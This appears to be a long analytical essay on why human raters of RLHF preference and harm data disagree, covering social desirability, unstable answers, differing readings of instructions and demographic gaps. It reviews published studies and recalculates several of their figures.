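Raters who want to please the same employer share a bias, and like other shared biases, it increases their agreement when it makes their labels more one-sided. It can reduce their agreement when it pushes them away from the view most of them would otherwise hold.

Raters may also belong to groups with different norms, which can push their answers in different directions. In surveys about sex, for example, women tend to report too few past opposite-sex partners and men too many. Krumpal cites an experiment in which this gap narrowed when people filled in the questionnaire themselves. The next table applies the idea to a pool of two equally large groups, where half of each group would flag a joke as offensive if they felt no pressure.

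| Pressure | Share flagging in group 1 / group 2 | Disagreement within a group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both groups towards flagging | 70% / 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Groups in opposite directions | 70% / 30% | 42% | 58% | 50% |

Opposite norms increase disagreement between the groups, but total disagreement stays the same in this example because members of the same group agree more often. A developer who looked only at the overall agreement rate would miss this shift.

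Total disagreement rises if the raters had mostly agreed before. Suppose 10% of each group would flag a political joke, and pressure within one group raises that group's share to 50%. Disagreement in the whole pool then rises from 18% to 42%.

Social desirability is more likely to push paid raters in the same direction than in opposite ones, because the audience for their labels is probably their shared employer. Raters with opposite politics may have friends with opposite norms, but those friends never see the labels. Group norms can still influence raters through self-image, since a person may not want to be someone who laughs at a joke their group disapproves of. Raters may also disagree about what the employer wants, in which case trying to please it would make their labels differ.

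### An experiment that would measure it

The rater experiments by Kern and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues varied the screens and the tone of the responses, so they cannot show whether raters adapt their ratings to an employer. To find out, a developer would need to vary what raters believe about who sees their labels and what consequences those labels have.

An experiment could randomly assign raters to two conditions. In the first, the project stores labels under each rater's name, a supervisor reviews them, and raters with unusual labels may lose the work. In the second, the project pays a fixed amount, keeps no link between labels and names, and removes nobody. Both groups would judge the same pairs, some about harm or politics and some about neutral subjects such as recipes.

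If raters seek the employer's approval, the monitored group should choose the cautious response more often in the sensitive pairs, with little difference in the neutral ones. The experiment would also show whether monitoring changes the disagreement within and between political groups. By the usual formula, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% with 80% probability takes about 1,570 independent labels per condition. If each rater judges 20 sensitive pairs and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.10, each condition needs about 230 raters.

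Monitoring could also change how carefully people work. Unmonitored raters might read less, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions distort labels by changing the rater's state. Including pairs in which one response contains a clear factual mistake would help distinguish a change in effort from a wish for approval. If unmonitored raters miss more mistakes, they are probably making less effort. If they find just as many but choose fewer cautious responses, a wish for approval is the more likely reason that monitored raters choose caution.

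The promise of anonymity should be brief. Krumpal cites experiments in which elaborate assurances of confidentiality made people less willing to take part, even though the topics were not sensitive. Raters would also have to believe the promise, which may be difficult if they log in with the account they are paid through.

A second experiment could vary who requests the labels and why. One group of raters might work for an AI company that wants a safer chatbot, another for the same company when it wants fewer needless refusals, and a third for a university studying public opinion. If these descriptions are true, the experiment requires no deception. Labels that shift towards each stated purpose would indicate a demand effect if the instructions still ask for the rater's own opinion. Otherwise, raters would just be following different instructions.

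Developers can also ask raters about their colleagues. Bursztyn and colleagues describe surveys that asked some participants how many people would say they agreed with a policy, and others how many would truly agree. Similar answers suggested that social desirability mattered little. Developers could likewise ask some raters how many of their colleagues would call a response harmful, and others how many would really think so. A large gap would show that raters expect their colleagues to hide their views, but those expectations could be wrong.

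A developer could also run a list experiment. Half of the raters would see four responses and say how many they find harmful, and the other half would see the same four plus the response in question. The developer would learn what share of raters privately consider that response harmful. Even with 2,000 raters, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the method could check a handful of disputed responses but not supply labels for training.

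## Answers given without a settled opinion

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Unlike a respondent who hides drug use from an interviewer, someone who has never thought about a trade treaty has no true answer to hide. Raters may be in the same position when they must score a greeting or judge advice on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers look for such answers by asking the same person again, since a rater with no settled view will often give a different answer the second time.

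### Why answers change

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in repeated interviews. On several issues, the answers correlated only weakly. Converse concluded that many respondents had no attitude on these issues and had answered more or less at random. Survey methodologists call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

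Other political scientists, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, replied that vague questions cause much of the instability. A person with a firm view may still answer differently if the question can be read in two ways. Suppose answers to a yes/no question have a correlation of 0.4 between any two interviews. This could happen if 40% of respondents never change their answer and 60% answer at random each time. It could also happen if everyone has a fixed opinion but the vague question leads them to give the wrong answer 18% of the time.

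Interviewing the same people four times can show whether they change their answers because they are choosing between two answers at random or because the question is vague. Among people who changed their answer between the first and second interviews, the third and fourth answers will match half the time if everyone is choosing at random, and 70% of the time if they have fixed opinions and the question is vague.

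In 1992, John Zaller offered an account between these two, in which people hold many considerations about an issue, some on each side, and answer based on whichever come to mind. Suppose three quarters of a rater's considerations favour a frank response over a cautious one. If the rater thinks of only one, they will choose the frank response 75% of the time. If they think of three and follow the majority, they will choose it 84% of the time. So more thought should make a rater more consistent, even if their considerations stay the same.

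The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but value B more highly when they judge each separately. People also choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality."

These accounts have different consequences for training. Unlike a non-attitude, an answer built from passing considerations contains some information about the responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on a choice that a rater would make 75% of the time.

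### Asking raters again

The most detailed retest evidence comes from moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the side each patient appeared on and the order of their features shuffled.

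Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. Their choices were less stable when they found the decision difficult.

So many repeats allow a rough test of Converse's idea, assuming that everyone saw each pair twenty times. If about a third of participants had chosen at random and the rest had never changed their answers, the average stability would be 86%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points between people. If everyone had wavered equally, the standard deviation would be about 8 points. The observed figure was about 14, so people seem to differ by degree in how settled their choices are.

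Preference labels can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Each comparison was between two responses to one of the rater's own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to the rater's personal information and one without. Some of the changes may not have been reversals, because raters could also call the responses about the same. Strong preferences held more often than slight ones, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

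Clear categories help people label consistently. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled news topics twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people assigned labels such as "annoying". One gave the same label again on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other on 67.

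Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. All their repeated scores were within one point of the originals, even with the two responses in reverse order. But agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low, with an alpha of 0.329. Chew and colleagues found in a case study that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, which would not happen if their answers varied at random.

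### Why inconsistent raters disagree with each other

Suppose rater 1 chooses response A with probability p1 and rater 2 does so with probability p2. If each judgment is independent, then

disagreement between the two = their average disagreement with themselves + (p1 − p2)²

The last term, the squared difference between the two raters' probabilities, cannot be negative, so their rate of disagreement with each other is at least the average of their rates of disagreement with themselves. If both choose A with probability 0.8, each contradicts their own earlier choice 32% of the time, and they disagree with each other equally often. If one chooses A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, the squared difference adds 36 percentage points, and they disagree with each other 68% of the time.

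In the most evenly divided pair of kidney patients, 52.9% of choices went to one patient, so two different people would disagree about 50% of the time. One person's choices on two occasions differed about 20% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published stability figures. The formula therefore attributes about 20 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement to wavering and the other 30 to lasting differences between people.

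The same calculation isn't possible for the personalised responses, because each participant judged answers to their own queries. If other raters were as inconsistent as these participants when judging shared items, they could agree with one another at most 68% of the time. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so they were presumably more consistent or had easier comparisons.

The limit applies only if judgments on different occasions are independent. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. Their scoring had evidently changed in similar ways between the rounds.

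A model can match raters' labels more often than the raters agree with one another. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons and calls this a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. But if experts chose the better report 83% of the time in every pair, they would agree with one another about 71% of the time, and a model that always picked the better report would match 83% of their labels. The upper bound would be as low as 71.4% only if experts were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

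### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. The first is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models about topics of their choice. They scored each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

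Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs, or 19.9%. But in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold of 0.90, they report 24,138 among 43,933 pairs, or 54.9%. The appendix figures fit better with the paper's average gap of 23.7 points and its statement that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, so the share of inconsistent scores in PRISM remains unclear.

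Some of these gaps may be legitimate, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistencies involved identical responses, although 135 involved identical prompts. The rate in the larger pool also stayed between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold was 0.60 or 1.00. If the rate measured instability, it should fall as the items become more alike.

The 44 cases with an identical prompt, response and model give stronger evidence. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand into 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), 4 measurement artefacts (9%) and 1 genuine but unsettled preference (2%). An artefact is a score that suggests confusion or inattention, such as 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt.

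| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artefact | Unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political content | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues' coding rules largely produce the strong link between content and category that they take as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They called a case a non-attitude if they could not imagine a stable preference about its content, as with greetings. The two main categories hardly differ in their scores, with average gaps of 36.5 and 33.1 points.

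Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the cases also cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected only repeats with a gap of at least 15 points. Greetings probably dominate because people who write their own prompts rarely repeat anything else word for word. Only four cases concerned moral or political content, where the researchers consider unstable preferences most worrying.

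PRISM was not designed as a retest, and other features of it could produce gaps between scores. The first message in a conversation received up to four responses from different models, and later messages received two from the same model. A greeting might therefore get a lower score beside a livelier one, or a participant might see two identical responses at once and favour one arbitrarily. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may mean the participant never moved the slider, if it started in the middle. Kirk and colleagues expected the slider to add some noise within each person's scores.

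### Similar requests in PluriHarms

For the second dataset, from *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline cases. Nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent and expected one prompt to seem more harmful in each of the other four.

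The last column of the table shows the share of raters who failed the test. For equivalent pairs, raters failed if their two scores differed by more than 30 points. For the other pairs, they failed if they scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

| Topic of the pair | Expected to be more harmful | Average scores | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Neither | 6.2 / 6.2 | 5.0% |
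| Finding weaknesses in an app | Neither | 48.2 / 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety | Neither | 79.6 / 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First | 85.9 / 79.5 | 3.0% |
| School records | Second | 28.4 / 51.1 | 7.4% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Second | 68.2 / 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second | 63.1 / 68.4 | 11.2% |

In total, raters failed in 78 of 673 comparisons, or 11.6%. This is a better estimate than the paper's headline figure for PluriHarms of 240 of 673, or 35.7%, which counts every gap of at least 15 points. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of those 240 gaps went in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues called correct.

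A single researcher decided which pairs of prompts were equivalent. One rater scored the two reactor prompts at 100 and 0, which Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to surface wording. But one prompt was about ignoring alarms and the other was about maximising power output, and a rater who knows little about reactors might take the second for ordinary engineering. Since nobody scored the same wording twice, the test also can't separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary inconsistency in a rater's scores.

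### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm labels in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random sets of the rater's scores

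They read a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65.

However, the ratio compares scores for different prompts, and prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who carefully distinguishes them gets a higher ratio than one who scores them all 100.

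Strict raters could also have low ratios because the scale stops at 100. Suppose five prompts on a dangerous theme deserve scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five on a harmless theme deserve 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A lenient rater gives exactly these scores. A strict rater adds 30 points to each but cannot exceed 100, so four of the five dangerous prompts receive 100. On the dangerous theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.20 and the strict rater's is 0.03, even though each would give exactly the same scores again if asked to repeat the ratings.

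The strict rater has the higher ratio on the harmless theme (0.33 against 0.20), so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes. A simulation of perfectly consistent raters who differ only in strictness would show how much of the −0.65 could come from the scale alone. Until someone runs one, strictness remains a possible explanation for most of the 13-point gap.

The effect on majority labels also looks smaller than the paper states. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent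 half would then flip 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, because so many prompts were borderline.

Developers could not screen out raters with high ratios by asking about their background. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and other characteristics, and none clearly predicted the ratio. These traits had little to explain, because differences between raters made up about 11% of the variance that remained in their model. Differences between themes made up about half, perhaps because raters in general have less settled opinions on some themes, or only because the prompts in some themes differ more in harmfulness.

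### Could working conditions change a rater's answers?

Raters might also change their answers because their state has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, alters what raters reward. Strained raters might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical advice. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and contains no data from raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it acknowledges that little is known about working conditions in preference ranking.

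Such a shift could go unnoticed because it may barely change how often raters disagree. Suppose raters would normally choose the comforting response half the time, and strain raises this to 65% for a fifth of the labels. The overall share of comforting choices rises to 53%, but disagreement falls only from 50% to 49.8%.

The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content.
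- The resulting style appears in a model's answers about trauma or loneliness, but hardly in neutral ones.
- Models trained by differently treated raters differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation and less redirection to advice or other help.
- When a prompt mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies do not publish. Even with those records, a link between exposure and preferences could arise because the tasks changed over time. The other predictions concern models, whose style could equally come from a company's design choices or from other training data.

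The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed style measures are reliable, but it could not show that raters' distress caused that style. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons used in that training.

An experiment with raters would be more informative. The paper suggests comparing their judgments under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review. Raters could judge a set of pairs of responses, be randomly assigned to a session on distressing or ordinary material, and then judge the same pairs again. The group given ordinary material would show how much judgments change without the distressing material. If the other group shifted further towards comforting responses, the difference between the groups would measure the effect of the distressing material.

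## Different readings of the same instructions

Raters can hold the same opinions, answer consistently and still disagree, because they understand the question differently. For example, someone might tell a chatbot they have just lost their job. Response A explains how to claim unemployment benefit, and response B offers sympathy. Two raters agree that A is more informative and B is more supportive. Asked which response is more helpful, one takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses A, while the other takes it to mean supportive and chooses B. Each would make the same choice again next week, so consistency checks cannot detect the problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

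These two raters agree whenever one response is better in both respects. If A's lead over B in informativeness and its lead in support are normally distributed across pairs, with a correlation of r, then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Two raters who never contradict themselves will agree half the time if their scores are uncorrelated, 67% of the time if the correlation is 0.5, and about 73% of the time if it is 0.65. The InstructGPT raters also agreed about 73% of the time, so that much disagreement is possible even when each rater is consistent.

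### Testing whether a question means the same to everyone

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains. Researchers ask several questions about one trait and describe the answers to each question as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

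The loading is how much the answers change with the trait. If "helpful" were one of several questions about emotional support, its loading would be high among raters who read it as supportive and lower among those who read it as informative. Researchers estimate the baselines and loadings for each group and reject strong invariance if either differs significantly between groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey of 1,343 people, tested metric invariance before comparing groups by gender, age, region, socioeconomic status and education, and found that it held for all five comparisons.

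Researchers can also test individual questions for differential item functioning by comparing the answers of people from different groups who have the same level of the trait. Suppose a depression questionnaire asks whether people cry easily, and women say yes more often than men whose other answers show the same level of depression. The question then works differently for women and men, and counting it the same way for both would distort the comparison.

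A developer could adapt this test by asking raters which response is more accurate, more informative and warmer, as well as which is more helpful. If raters from two countries give the same answers to the narrow questions but different answers to the question about helpfulness, they interpret "helpful" differently. This conclusion holds only if the narrow questions mean the same thing in both countries. The test also relies on comparing groups, so it would miss two interpretations that are equally common in every country.

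Even a clear result would not show whether the groups read the word differently or value warmth differently, and the remedy depends on which it is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may help where values really differ, whereas a question that people read differently needs rewriting.

### Interviews, vignettes and rules

The most direct way to find out how people understand a question is a cognitive interview, in which people think aloud while they answer and the researcher notes where they hesitate or misunderstand. A few interviews can be enough to improve a questionnaire. For *Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences* (2023), researchers interviewed four people and then highlighted phrases such as "at your workplace" so that respondents would not overlook the setting.

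Some labelling projects have borrowed the method. Before collecting labels for *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018), the researchers had seven people narrate their work on the task and adjusted the instructions where participants were confused. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes 30-minute interviews with candidates for labelling online comments, used mainly to select raters who could explain their choices clearly. Neither project collected preference labels.

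Anchoring vignettes help when people use a scale differently. For example, respondents rate their own health and that of several fictional people, described to everyone in the same words. If one respondent calls a fictional person's health "good" and another calls it "poor", the researcher can adjust their ratings of themselves accordingly. Raters already judge something other than themselves, so any item they share can serve as a vignette. But this method depends on everyone understanding the same thing by "health". A developer who wanted to detect different readings of "helpful" would need pairs like the one about the lost job, in which the readings lead to different choices.

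*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a method similar to the vignette method. Raters scored language models' answers to questions about documents and explained each score in writing. GPT-4 then used a fixed rubric to turn each score and explanation into a number from 0 to 100. The new numbers matched those of experts well, but the overall correlation between raters did not change, so putting raters on one scale evidently did not make them rank the answers more alike.

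No published study seems to have tested preference labels for differential item functioning, although Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it. In related work, Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale of hatefulness from people's answers to their ten questions and another from language models' answers, and compared the two. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applied factor analysis to 30 measures from HUMAINE, the collection of language model comparisons. The researchers had expected five separate dimensions, but the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so there was no evidence that people judged these two qualities separately. Raters given narrower criteria in place of "helpful" may likewise not judge them separately.

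Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use raters' labels to infer how they read their instructions. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in each of 350 conversations. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. A program then looked for simple rules, built from these concepts, that reproduced each rater's labels. The researchers compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

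Some raters flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful but the chatbot responded safely. They seem to have judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge only the response. Others flagged responses that changed the subject instead of objecting, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a misunderstanding and trace the other two to gaps in the safety policy. The rules show what a rater reacted to, but not why. A rater might understand the task and still consider a friendly response to a hateful user unsafe.

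### The same responses in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the data, the annotators or the format of the task. They took 720 items from Anthropic's RLHF data, each with a conversation and two possible responses. Half the items were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The raters were 33 graduate students who had an hour of training, and two of them judged each item.

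The same students worked in both formats at different times. In one, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and marked how much better the chosen one was. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived a choice from each student's two separate scores to compare the formats directly.

| Choices compared | Same choice | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
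| Two students, both choices derived from scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| One student, direct choice and derived choice | 60% | 0.50 |

Students agreed with each other to a similar degree in both formats, so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference labels are better than scores. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports a larger gap, with raters agreeing on 57.3% of comparisons and 44.2% of single scores. But those percentages are not corrected for chance, and the two tasks had different answer options.

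The two students rarely disagreed strongly about the same items in both formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the students' labels were at least three points apart, which happened for 9.8% of scores and 13% of preferences. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and on who does the labelling.

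The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because two labels per item are too few to show reliably how contentious it is. Suppose the same 44% of items were contentious in both formats, and two students differed by three points on a contentious item a quarter of the time. About 11% of items would then count as ambiguous in each format, but the overlap would be only 0.25. The two measures also reflect different rating habits, since a student's general severity affects scores but not preferences.

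Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. A student's direct and derived choices matched 60% of the time, but two direct choices made weeks apart might not have matched much more often.

The finding about annotators compares people with language models rather than with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from eight models by measuring how predictable the two responses were under each model. Most pairs of models agreed with a kappa above 0.8, and the items they disagreed on hardly overlapped with the students' ambiguous items. The largest models had only 8 billion parameters, and the predictability of a response does not necessarily reflect its quality.

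Different readings probably contributed to all of these figures. The students judged "quality", which Dsouza and Kovatchev left undefined to encourage personal interpretations. A third condition with a definition would have shown how much disagreement the lack of one caused.

### What divides raters

Zhang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen pairs of responses where raters had disagreed about which response they preferred, 100 from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes of the disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could have several causes.

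| Category | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses follow different valid readings of the user's request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | Appeal of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
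| Refusals: safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | One response helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

The "underspecified task" is the user's request, not the raters' instructions. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line and asked what to do next. Raters who prefer different responses may agree about what "helpful" means and differ only about what the user wanted.

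Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters often want different amounts of detail, even though raters on average favour longer responses. They conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences or interpretations rather than rater error.

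That conclusion rests on the researchers' reading of the pairs, since they did not ask the raters to explain their choices. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappa was about 0.59, so they often named different causes. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, which makes style an easy explanation to find. Classifying pairs on which raters agreed would show whether those differ less in style. A rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces may like brevity or may take "helpful" to mean quick to use, and the categories do not distinguish between these reasons.

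### How much disagreement instructions can remove

Detailed instructions can remove most disagreement, at least about hate speech. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

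| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not reduce disagreement, but the detailed guidelines cut it from 27.5% to 6.3%. By a rough calculation from the table, the rarer label made up between 17% and 21% of labels in each group, so the guidelines did not produce agreement merely by leading people to label nearly every tweet the same way.

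Preference labels would probably improve less. A hate speech policy has to define one category, but instructions for comparing responses have to cover every kind of request and specify how much accuracy, brevity or warmth should count. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often general principles settle such comparisons. It used 21 principles that members of the public had helped to write, and GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured in two sets of safety data. At least two principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either all favoured the same response or favoured neither.

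Even when the principles favored the same response, the human raters chose the other one in 28.9% of those pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. But the raters had never received this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, so the figures do not show how often raters would ignore written instructions. Adding principles would settle some of the pairs that no principle on the list covers, but would probably also create new conflicts.

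Instructions can settle some matters of style. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to penalise responses in the wrong language and to check whether code followed established conventions and had sufficient comments. The language rule leaves little room for interpretation, but raters may still disagree about how many comments are sufficient. Clearer instructions don't address other causes of disagreement. A rater who overlooks a factual error needs more time or expertise, and one who has no settled view may waver however the instructions are worded.

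### Whose standard the labels express

When strict rules make raters agree, their ratings may no longer reflect what people think. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a study of television violence whose designers worked hard to get their raters to agree, and succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear procedures and practice rounds, but advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively.

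Röttger and colleagues accept that detailed guidelines encode one belief, and argue that this is sometimes the goal. A company that moderates posts needs labels that follow its policy, so disagreement reveals a rater's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should ask raters for their own judgment and keep the disagreement. They criticise projects that never choose between these aims, because the resulting labels neither represent a range of beliefs nor consistently reflect one.

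The objection to strict instructions is therefore decisive when a developer says that its model reflects the public's values, but much weaker when the developer openly applies its own policy. Vague instructions do not keep the developer's values out either. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Selecting raters this way can impose the researchers' standard without writing it down, while published guidelines can at least be read and criticised by outsiders.

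Some instructions clear up misunderstandings without settling questions of value. A clearer instruction to judge only the response, for example, would still have left the DICES raters to decide for themselves what is unsafe. Telling them whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a hateful user would have settled a question of value for them. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of instruction is often blurred, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

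Developers could let raters make the choice by asking them which response is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive. If raters agree on the first two questions and differ on the third, they probably weigh the qualities differently. For projects that do want to enforce a policy, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters record the guideline they relied on for each item. When two raters disagree, the developer can then see whether they applied different rules or understood the same rule differently.

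## How much disagreement demographics explain

Raters may read a task differently or apply a different standard because of their age, sex, race or politics. Researchers have compared the labels given by different demographic groups, mostly for offensive or toxic text. Some found clear differences between groups, while others found that demographics hardly help predict a rater's label. Both can be correct, because even a large gap between groups can leave most disagreement unexplained.

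### Group gaps and individual disagreement

Suppose a rater pool consists of two groups of equal size, and 60% of group 1 but only 40% of group 2 call a text offensive, so half of the pool calls it offensive. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance.

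If one group of raters prefers a response 60% of the time and another prefers it 40% of the time, agreement between two raters hardly depends on whether they belong to the same group. Two raters from the same group agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and two from different groups agree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). With two groups of equal size, the difference between these agreement rates always equals the square of the gap between the groups' preference rates, here 0.2², or 4 percentage points.

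| Share calling the text offensive (group 1 / group 2) | Variance explained by group | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
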